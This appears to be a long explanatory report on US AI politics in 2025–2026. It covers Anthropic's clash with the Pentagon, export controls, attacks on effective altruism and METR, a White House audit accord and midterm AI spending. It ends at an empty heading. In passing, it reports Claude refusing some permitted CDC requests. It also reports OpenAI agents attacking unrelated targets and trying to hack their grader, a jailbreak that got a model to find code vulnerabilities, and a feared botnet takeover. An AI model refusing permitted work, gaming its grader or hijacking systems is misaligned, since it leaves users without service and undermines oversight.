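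In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It thought Claude was too unreliable for the weapons, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Neither objection was about human extinction, although both came from the company's testing of what its models could safely do.

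From December 4 Amodei and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, politely exchanged draft contracts by email, but the two sides were less polite in public. A memorandum of January 9 from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In a long essay published that month, Amodei called for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies.

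Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier could have a veto over the military. He said that if Anthropic did not accept his terms by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created with sabotage in mind. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later observed that these threats were inconsistent, because the second would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

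Amodei publicly refused on February 26, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, Trump denounced the company as radical left and woke, and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". He ordered military contractors not to do any business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal designation was dated March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

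### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so on March 9 the company sued in two courts.

| | San Francisco district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law Hegseth used | A defence procurement statute | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| First ruling | March 26: blocked the designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
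| Main ruling | August 27: the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic | September 25: the designation was lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin found that the Pentagon had largely abandoned its original reasons. Michael had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. But the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other AI models. The remaining reason was a lack of trust, which officials had blamed partly on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin ruled that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic for criticising it.

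The majority in Washington was much more deferential. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, had made a related argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may decline the government's business, but argued that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty.

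This argument holds even if nobody at Anthropic would sabotage anything. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A commander in battle could not wait for the supplier to do that. But while doubts about reliability are a reason for the Pentagon to buy a different model, they don't explain why a contractor should stop using Claude for its payroll.

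Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

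The courts also disagreed about whether the government was punishing Anthropic for its opinions. The government argued that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that officials acted only when it refused their contract terms. Lin answered that the restrictions had been in force for two years and that the private talks had stayed friendly. The harsh measures came immediately after Amodei's public refusal. The appeals court majority rejected the retaliation claim. On either account, officials had tolerated Anthropic's safety advocacy until it conflicted with something they wanted.

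In a memo to staff that leaked in March, Amodei said he thought the Pentagon disliked Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, because it favoured AI regulation and because it had kept to its limits. OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the ban, and Amodei dismissed the agreement's safety measures as "safety theater".

The refusal is hard to explain as regulatory capture, because it imposed no rule on Anthropic's rivals and gave one of them an opportunity. Anthropic might have hoped that refusing the Pentagon would impress its employees and customers, but in February it could not have known whether their approval would outweigh the loss of federal business. The refusal is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic meant what it said about weapons and surveillance. It is weaker evidence about the company's motives for wanting regulation, because people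 can be principled about one subject and self-serving about another.

### The June 2026 export controls

In a letter on June 12, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure it complied.

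The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the method was to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, but government testers had helped to attack Fable's safeguards before its release, so officials presumably knew something about them.

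Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The Washington Examiner reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had already withdrawn the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added more safeguards. Customers regained access on July 1.

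Anthropic repeated in its June 12 statement that the government should be able to block unsafe AI models, through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". The company deserves credit for still saying this on the day the government blocked its best products. But its interests had changed, because a law with clear criteria would now protect it from another Friday-evening letter. Its support for such a law is therefore weaker evidence of its sincerity than it would have been a year earlier.

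The administration had also shown that the government could already stop a frontier model, a power many safety advocates had wanted it to have. It had done so without a public standard for deciding which models were too dangerous.

### What officials wanted to hear

Throughout these disputes, officials kept talking to Anthropic. In December 2025 its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, testified to a Senate subcommittee about competition with China (*Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*). The company briefed senior officials at several agencies before announcing a first version of Mythos on April 7, 2026. On April 17 Amodei held talks at the White House about working together on the model, which Anthropic described in its court evidence as "productive and constructive". Around that time, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting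 to use the model. Meanwhile, government lawyers were defending the claim that Anthropic was a risk to national security.

When Anthropic's staff asked whether Amodei could meet President Trump, officials discouraged the idea. Amodei was "a little too weird" for Trump, according to a senior official quoted in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). According to the same article, the White House and its allies thought Anthropic had too many Democrats, Biden-era liberals and strange Californians. These are objections to Anthropic's politics and manners. Being a technology company is unlikely to have been the problem, since OpenAI was one too.

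Most of this access was about cybersecurity, China and contracts, which officials already cared about. It is much harder to find a safety rule that the administration adopted because Anthropic argued for it. The company did say that many recommendations in Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan reflected its own submission, including faster permits for data centres, which every AI company wanted, and stronger safety testing. But it was still asking for transparency standards and tighter export controls after the plan came out.

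Because the Pentagon used Claude, Anthropic was able to tell Hegseth in person that AI was too unreliable for autonomous weapons. A nonprofit could have made the same argument, but Hegseth would probably never have met its director. Hegseth agreed that Anthropic's concern was understandable but rejected the argument.

### The company's losses and the field's

Anthropic lost some business and a lot of goodwill among officials. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a Food and Drug Administration contract, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The company told the court that if the bans took full effect, it would lose at least half of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in total 2026 revenue. Anthropic made this forecast as a party to the lawsuit, and Lin's injunction of March 26 prevented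 much of the damage. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and its annualised revenue grew from $47 billion that month to $65 billion by August, despite the 18 days without its best models.

Independent safety groups had no federal contracts of this kind to lose, and New York and Illinois still enacted their safety laws. Anthropic's lawsuit also attracted some allies the field doesn't usually have. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs on Anthropic's side from retired military officers, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute and several technology trade associations. Dean Ball, the critic of SB 1047, signed one with Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813. These allies objected to the government's conduct for many different reasons, so few are likely to help with the next safety bill.

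The groups mainly suffered damage to their reputations by association. Hegseth attacked effective altruism by name, which implicated many people who had nothing to do with Anthropic's contract. Sources inside the companies may also become more cautious. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the sanctions would discourage professional debate about how people might misuse AI. If they were right, this would also hurt outside groups, which rely on such employees to learn what is happening inside the labs.

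### A "DMV for AI"

In August 2026, Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, repeated his accusation of regulatory capture on a podcast he co-hosted. The investor Gavin Baker said on the podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker also blamed Amodei's warnings for the public's dislike of AI. Sacks called the supposed remark "hubristic". Anthropic's communications chief called Baker's account of it "complete and utter nonsense".

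According to Kahn, Amodei answered on X that Anthropic had tried "very hard" to propose rules that would slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage by exempting companies with low revenue or training costs and less capable models. He attributed the public's hostility to a "crisis of trust". He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the promised benefits.

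Sacks replied that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. He argued that US developers would have to wait for their models to be approved while Chinese developers carried on. He thought frontier AI was too powerful to centralise and that Amodei wanted to keep it in a few hands.

Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, sided with Amodei. He pointed out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, although he admitted that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow. The comparison is a bit generous to regulators. A restaurant that waits three months for an inspection can still sell the same food, but a new AI model may be out of date by then. Exempting weaker models would shorten the queue, but any company about to catch up with Anthropic would still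 have to wait.

It would also have been odd for Anthropic to want a licensing office as a weapon against its competitors in 2026, because Trump's appointees might well have run it, and they had spent much of the year trying to stop people from using Claude. Sacks's fear of centralised power was reasonable, but officials already had a good deal of that power. In June they took two models off the market with a letter, which would have been harder for a regulator bound by published criteria.

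## The 2026 campaign against effective altruism

Until September 2026, the Trump administration's complaints about AI safety mostly concerned Anthropic. That month they widened into a campaign against effective altruism and the people and organizations associated with it, including METR, the evaluator that Anthropic was about to let into its offices. Two weeks later, the White House announced that AI companies would submit to outside audits, which AI safety advocates had wanted for years.

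### Amodei's plan to slow down

In an essay published on September 12, Dario Amodei asked AI companies to slow down. The heads of other large AI companies soon joined his call, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly that summer, and because of the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

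Amodei wanted every frontier company to give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same sort of access as its own employees, and he committed Anthropic to this at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not want companies to stop training models, but he thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

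Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for slowing down. Karpf agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but asked why the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. A general slowdown would suit whichever company is ahead. Altman's and Musk's support counts against this explanation, since their companies had less of a lead to protect. However, all three men might prefer limits they helped write to limits written by Congress.

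### The administration's response

Within days, President Trump called the idea a hoax and told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that "the robots will not be taking over." *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) collects other officials' statements from that week. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei over the military's use of Claude, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks complained of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations linked to EA.

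The administration's main argument against slowing down was that China would catch up. Forlini adds that officials worried about the stock market, which AI companies had lifted. Neither concern has much to do with effective altruism, but Trump's allies already disliked Amodei's politics, which made him an easier opponent than the other company heads who wanted a slowdown.

One White House official made a better argument, telling Curi that if the companies thought the situation was so dire, they had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". This is true, but a company that slows down alone will probably lose customers to one that doesn't, which is why Amodei wanted the government to help them act together.

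In the week of September 21, a memo about effective altruism began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, reported on September 24 that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work at the White House. The adviser wrote that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that Amodei and his sister Daniela had helped build EA, and called their connections "The Anthropic knot". The memo also covered abortion, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried, without tying any of them directly to Amodei.

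### How accurate was the memo?

The memo was most accurate about personal ties. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, ran Open Philanthropy, and Dario Amodei had advised the foundation and shared a house with Karnofsky. Scribner notes that *TIME* found deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff and funders. But Dario Amodei did not found the movement, which began with two Oxford philosophers.

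The claim about a pipeline is partly right. Donors linked to effective altruism (EA) paid for much of the AI safety field's research and recruitment. But the worry about AI risk is older than EA, and EA grants do not explain why Musk, one of the richest people in the world, wanted to slow AI development.

The memo was least fair about effective altruists' beliefs. Its author accused them of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans, mistaking impartiality for a preference for outsiders. An effective altruist who buys malaria nets for a poor country usually does so because a dollar saves more lives there, not because foreigners matter more. Some effective altruists do argue that shrimp matter, but that is very different from preferring shrimp to their families. The author had better reason to expect conservatives to dislike the movement's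 politics. According to Forlini, a 2024 survey on the movement's own forum found that 70% of effective altruists lean left, and some have advocated open borders.

The memo also said that EA puts "future hypothetical people over the living". This is a fairer description of the movement's longtermists. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, a project that reduces the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. If 10 trillion possible future people also count, it saves about 10 million, which would outweigh almost any charity for the living. But Amodei's fear of a takeover of the internet within a year doesn't depend on this calculation, because the victims would be people already alive.

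### METR and guilt by association

By mid-September the campaign had extended to METR, which the New York Post attacked in an article. Gunther Eagleman (2026), a pro-Trump commentator, summarised the article on X in *The New York Post just named the group Silicon Valley wants*, calling METR a "far-left Effective Altruism outfit". He wrote that its roster included Amodei's old housemate, the housemate's wife, and staff funded by Democratic donors who had also invested in Anthropic.

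The housemate is presumably Paul Christiano, and METR grew out of his research centre. Curi reports that Christiano had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and is married to one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI's agents caused. METR replied that he joined the board only after the investigation had ended. This connection is more awkward than a house shared years ago and deserves more attention, although the New York Post's target was Anthropic.

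Other attacks had even less to do with METR's work. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by Foundation for Freedom Online, a conservative group that campaigns against online censorship, objected that METR's chief executive had advocated open borders. It also objected that METR collaborates with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half of its funding from the federal government.

This is guilt by association: rejecting a claim because of who the speaker knows or agrees with. It is a fallacy when the association doesn't make the speaker more likely to be wrong about the claim. For example, a person's opinion of immigration law is irrelevant to whether an AI agent broke into a server.

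An association is evidence of bias if people who have it would report different findings from people who don't. If an evaluator approves nine in ten safe models and one in ten dangerous ones, its approval is nine times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one, so the public can learn a lot from it. If friendship with the developer's staff led even a sincere evaluator to approve half of the dangerous models, its approval would be less than twice as likely for a safe model, and the public would learn little from it.

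Critics suspect METR of two biases that would work in opposite directions. If its staff absorbed their fears from effective altruism, they would probably exaggerate danger, but if they are protecting friends at Anthropic, they would probably play it down. METR's October judgment that the risk from Anthropic's models was low is therefore more believable under the first suspicion and less believable under the second. Critics who accuse METR of both biases need to say which is stronger.

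Kevin Bass (2026), a commentator on X, tried to combine them. He claimed that Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, held more than $7 billion of Anthropic shares and was the main funder of a network that included METR and alarming journalism about AI. He argued that METR therefore could not let Anthropic fail, and that frightening the public made Anthropic's models seem more powerful and regulation more likely. "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll," Bass wrote. That is false, because METR takes no money from AI companies and has many donors with no stake in Anthropic. The theory is also hard to test. Bass could say that a reassuring report protected Anthropic and that an alarming one advertised it, so nothing METR published would count against him.

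The sensible part of this criticism is that if ten researchers read the same forums, apply to the same funders and go to the same parties, their shared opinion is worth less than ten opinions formed separately. The remedy is to get opinions from outside the group as well, and to check the evidence. Gyges makes a stronger case against METR by asking whether its staff would meet the independence rules that accountants follow.

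### Disowning effective altruism

Anthropic had been trying to distance itself from EA since at least 2025. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* that year, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles Anthropic trains Claude to follow, said EA was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has insisted that he is not a member of the movement. The September essay discussed the diseases AI might cure before it discussed the dangers.

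None of this stopped the attacks. Denying membership means little when a movement has no membership list, and critics could still point to Amodei's brother-in-law. Denials may also look evasive when the history is easy to find. Anthropic might have done better to describe its EA ties openly and explain which of the movement's ideas it rejected, although officials who were determined to attack the company would probably have done so anyway.

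Disowning EA may still have helped with other audiences. EA also has critics among Democrats, including a donor invested in an AI company who told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous". But there is little sign that the campaign turned the public against warnings about AI, and Forlini reports that worry about AI seemed to grow during that time. EA itself got more attention than it had in years, and in October *The Economist* called it this century's biggest idea.

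### Critics from other directions

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticised effective altruism from the left long before the White House took an interest in it. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of seven ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. People who hold these views tend to expect technology to transform humanity and spread it through space, by means of superintelligent AI. On this account, many of those warning about such an AI share an outlook with the people racing to build it. They disagree about how dangerous it is, but both groups think it is coming and would be wonderful if it went well.

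Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, found support for the thesis in a New York Times profile of Amodei that November. In 2007 Amodei had spoken enthusiastically to a friend about *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil's book predicting that AI would overtake the human brain, and he was later involved in both EA and rationalism. Torres is a former transhumanist who once worked as Kurzweil's research assistant.

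The TESCREAL thesis explains well where the ideas came from and why people on opposite sides of the AI debate share so many assumptions. It is less useful for deciding whether the ideas are right, since an idea can come from science-fiction enthusiasts and still be true. It also groups people who want very different things. Yudkowsky wants everyone to stop building advanced AI, many effective altruists spend their money on preventing malaria and improving the welfare of chickens, and some transhumanists want superintelligence as soon as possible. It is therefore hard to predict what someone would ask Congress to do from their place in the bundle. Torres could reply that Congress should question the shared assumptions themselves, above all the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable.

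AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates the effects of automated systems, is more concerned with whose interests these ideas serve. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp argue that extinction is a convenient worry for an AI company. If AI stays under control, the company keeps making profits, and if everyone dies, the lost profits won't matter. Rules against discrimination or manipulation, however, could cost it money now. They also argue that a "10% chance of extinction" is falsely precise because it comes from asking experts for their opinions, not from repeated trials like a coin's chance of landing heads. In their view, multiplying that guess by trillions of future people makes it look like a measurement.

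The point about precision is right, but it applies to any danger that hasn't happened yet, and governments still have to decide what to do about those. The point about convenience was stronger when the danger was remote. By September 2026, AI agents had already hacked a company, and Amodei was proposing a remedy that could delay the products Anthropic sells. AlgorithmWatch could fairly answer that nobody had yet slowed down, and that what the companies agreed to that month required very little of them.

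### The White House accord

On September 29, five days after the story about the memo, Trump hosted technology leaders at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump compared to a constitution and called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formal self-regulation. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

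The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes one of the clearest explanations of the accord, from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. He said each company would review its own risks, then bring in outside auditors and evaluators, and its board would independently review their reports. Amodei called the accord only "a start". Sacks welcomed it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

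Anthropic had therefore kept its access despite the campaign against EA. Officials had once thought Amodei too weird to meet Trump, but he signed the president's accord along with everyone else. The administration had also accepted the principle of outside checks on AI companies, which was behind the first step of Amodei's plan, only two weeks after Trump dismissed fears of AI as a hoax.

Amodei's essay may not deserve much credit for this. The Hugging Face attack had embarrassed the whole industry, the midterm elections were five weeks away, and independent audits are a fairly standard response to a corporate scandal. Trump could hardly have presented an industry-wide agreement without one of the industry's leading companies. An independent safety group with Amodei's beliefs and friends would have been much easier to leave out.

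### Who gets to be an auditor?

The administration's AI task force adopted its charter on October 15 and had 120 days to work out what the government should do about advanced AI. It commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of AI models, and planned to consult frontier developers, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

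In early December the task force met the six companies to set dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum standards for those controls are due a month later. The promises remain voluntary, and the audits have no deadline. Emil Michael, who had called the ideology behind AI safety dystopian, attended the meeting as one of the task force's vice chairs. There is no sign that any independent safety group took part.

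The accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not specify what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could have its safety controls assessed by the firm that designed them, or request an audit so narrow that it misses the main dangers. Desai has an interest in stricter rules because Schellman sells accredited AI audits, but the accord does omit these details.

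METR and similar groups know the most about testing frontier models for dangerous behaviour. Before the accord, Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought these groups were too close to the leading companies. The alternatives include assurance firms like Schellman and contractors like Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI systems for its clients. Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs could review each other's models, and a former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack.

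These candidates have problems too, and it isn't clear that ties to effective altruism are a worse source of bias than the others. An assurance firm may know how to check that a company follows its procedures but not how to tell whether a model is hiding something. A rival lab would have the expertise, but it would also have a motive to find fault, or to agree quietly that neither lab will examine the other closely. Any firm that a company pays has a reason to please that company, because it wants to be hired again.

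Amodei wanted evaluators with something like an employee's access, who could examine how a company trains its models and report incidents. The accord lets a company choose its own auditor and, apparently, how much to show that auditor. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he asked for more than voluntary promises and proposed principles for AI legislation.

Anthropic had given METR's staff desks and internal tools by October, so the attacks did not deter it from working with METR. The other five companies have less reason to defend METR. If they all choose auditors with no links to EA, that could be because officials made METR a political liability, or because an accountancy firm is cheaper and asks easier questions.

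## Election money for and against AI regulation, 2025 to 2026

The promises in the White House accord will stay voluntary unless Congress turns them into law. In the 2026 elections, people who had grown rich from technology spent tens of millions of dollars to influence who was elected to Congress. Some wanted light regulation of AI and others wanted it to be strict. Anthropic and its staff were among the main donors on the strict side, so a candidate who worried about AI safety could now get help paid for with money from an AI company.

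### The three main groups

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, lists its biggest donors. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave another $25 million with his wife, Anna. (Brockman later cancelled a second gift of the same size.)

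The network copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as collecting a huge fund, punishing candidates who want rules the industry dislikes, and giving money to friendly candidates in both parties. The method can work without much spending, because a politician who has watched a colleague lose may stop raising the issue.

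Public First appeared a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. It centres on a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Public First Action, which has ties to a bipartisan super PAC, one that supports Democrats and one that supports Republicans. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and, by Gage's count, $40 million in total.

Guardrails Alliance is newer and more hostile to the industry, although some of its money comes from people who work in it. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that the group had raised $11.7 million by October.

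| | Leading the Future | Public First | Guardrails Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic, Dario Amodei, AI company staff | Technology workers, teachers' unions |
| Legal form | Super PACs | A 501(c)(4) and three super PACs | A super PAC and a 501(c)(4) |
| Aims | Light national rules that override state laws | Binding safety rules, and no preemption without adequate federal safeguards | Strong safety rules, workers' rights, and making AI money a liability for candidates |

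### The limit on Anthropic's gifts

According to Sledge, Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending Anthropic's money on elections. Stan describes the money as restricted to policy education. But Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports, based on federal filings, that the nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC between April and June. The super PAC was spending heavily on one New York candidate.

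This doesn't show that anyone broke the agreement. Public First Action could have kept Anthropic's money for education and sent other donors' money to the super PAC. The public can't check, because a 501(c)(4) does not have to name its donors.

The limit also restricts less than it appears to. Suppose a nonprofit has $10 million from other donors and planned to spend half on education and half on elections. If Anthropic's gift pays for the education, the nonprofit can spend the whole $10 million on elections, $5 million more than before, without putting any of Anthropic's money into a campaign.

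The limit did not apply to Anthropic's staff. Amodei gave $1 million to the bipartisan super PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million. The bipartisan super PAC passed nearly all the money it raised that quarter to the Democratic one. The limit did not keep Anthropic's name out of the campaign, if Anthropic hoped it would, because reporters routinely called these super PACs Anthropic's side.

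### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Both networks spent more on Alex Bores than on anyone else. Bores, the state assemblyman who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, entered the Democratic primary in October 2025 to succeed retiring Congressman Jerry Nadler. The district covers the middle of Manhattan and is so Democratic that the primary winner was likely to take the seat.

Leading the Future attacked almost at once. In an early advertisement, it argued that laws like Bores's would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (WYSU, 2026), an NPR story. (NPR disclosed that Anthropic is one of its financial supporters.) Leading the Future says that it supports regulation but that Congress should take the lead, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*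 (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026).

Bores made the attacks part of his campaign. He warned that the spending would frighten other legislators away from regulating AI, and he became nationally known as the underdog whom technology donors were trying to defeat. Technology donors then funded heavy spending for him too, through Public First's Democratic super PAC and You Can Push Back, a super PAC started by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic.

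On June 23 Bores came second to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher. Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family with a large following on social media, finished behind them.

Published totals for the race differ because they cover different groups and dates. A week before the vote, Brown and colleagues counted $7.6 million against Bores and more than $10 million for him, plus $3.5 million that Larsen had promised. Stan's later figures are more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future and about $15 million from Public First. Together they match WYSU's $23 million for groups linked to OpenAI or Anthropic. WYSU's total for all AI and technology groups is $29 million, and the $3.3 million spent by Larsen's super PAC accounts for more than half of the difference. Sledge's total for the two main networks is $21.3 million, slightly below Stan's, and the reason is unclear. Leicht's $19 million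 covers only Bores's side and is close to Public First's and Larsen's combined spending.

By any of these counts, Bores's allies outspent Leading the Future by a wide margin, and he still lost.

### Why Bores lost

Leading the Future targeted Bores, and he lost to Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also campaigned on AI safety. Even if the advertisements caused Bores's defeat, the $8.1 million the industry spent only replaced one supporter of the law with another. WYSU thinks the many advertisements, leaflets and texts mainly made Bores better known in a crowded field.

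Lasher may simply have been the stronger candidate. He had worked for Michael Bloomberg when Bloomberg was mayor, and Leicht describes him as having been the presumptive nominee from the start. Bores had worked for Palantir, a data company that many Democrats dislike. He said he quit over its immigration enforcement work, but some voters may still have held the job against him.

The role of big technology companies was one of several issues New York Democrats were arguing about that day. NPR's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (2026) also lists Israel and the appetite for younger politicians. Zohran Mamdani, the city's socialist mayor, endorsed candidates in three other House primaries, and all three won. Strauss's *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat* (2026) notes that he stayed out of this one. His endorsement might have mattered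 more than several million dollars of advertising.

Voters could also have disliked seeing AI money on both sides. Bores called his opponents "AI oligarchs" while a billionaire and the staff of an AI company were funding support for him. This explanation is plausible, but the election result alone isn't enough to confirm it.

The simplest explanation for the result is that Lasher started ahead and stayed ahead. Nobody knows how Bores would have done if both networks had ignored him, so the race is poor evidence that attacks by the industry can end a political career. It is better evidence that a candidate can't easily win with money from the AI safety side. Molly White, a researcher who tracks political spending by technology companies, told WYSU before the result that the super PACs were mainly trying to send a message to other candidates, but it is hard to draw a clear lesson from this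 race.

### Counting the national spending

Totals for the whole election vary even more. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives one of the largest, but most of that total is cryptocurrency money.

| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $43.3 million | AI super PACs' spending on congressional races by about mid-July | WYSU |
| $48 million | Safety groups and individual donors only, by mid-October | Curi |
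| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only | Sledge |
| $72.3 million | All AI-focused super PACs, up to November 6 | Gage |
| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | Stan |
| $250 million | Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together | White |

The $48 million is the hardest figure to compare with the others. It includes personal donations by researchers, among them one at OpenAI and one at the nonprofit Redwood Research. It also includes the $11.7 million that Guardrails Alliance had raised, some of which may not have gone to any race by October.

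The industry's side raised more money than the side that wanted more regulation, but spent less on federal races. In April, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). WYSU's figure in July was only a little over $75 million, perhaps because the announcement included pledges or a wider set of groups. By Gage's tally, super PACs on the industry's side spent $27.9 million on federal races, while those that wanted more regulation spent $44.4 million. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent. It had also put money into state politics, including a group that supported Byron Donalds for governor of Florida.

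The networks became cautious after the primaries. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to general election races that either party might win. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, told him the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centres, the buildings that house the computers that run AI. The networks may also have avoided contested seats because they are expensive, and because candidates who are certain to win are still grateful for support.

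Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, spent far more than the AI super PACs. *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) reports that he gave at least $276 million to help Republicans after July. A good part of it went to a super PAC supporting Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, who lost.

### The November results

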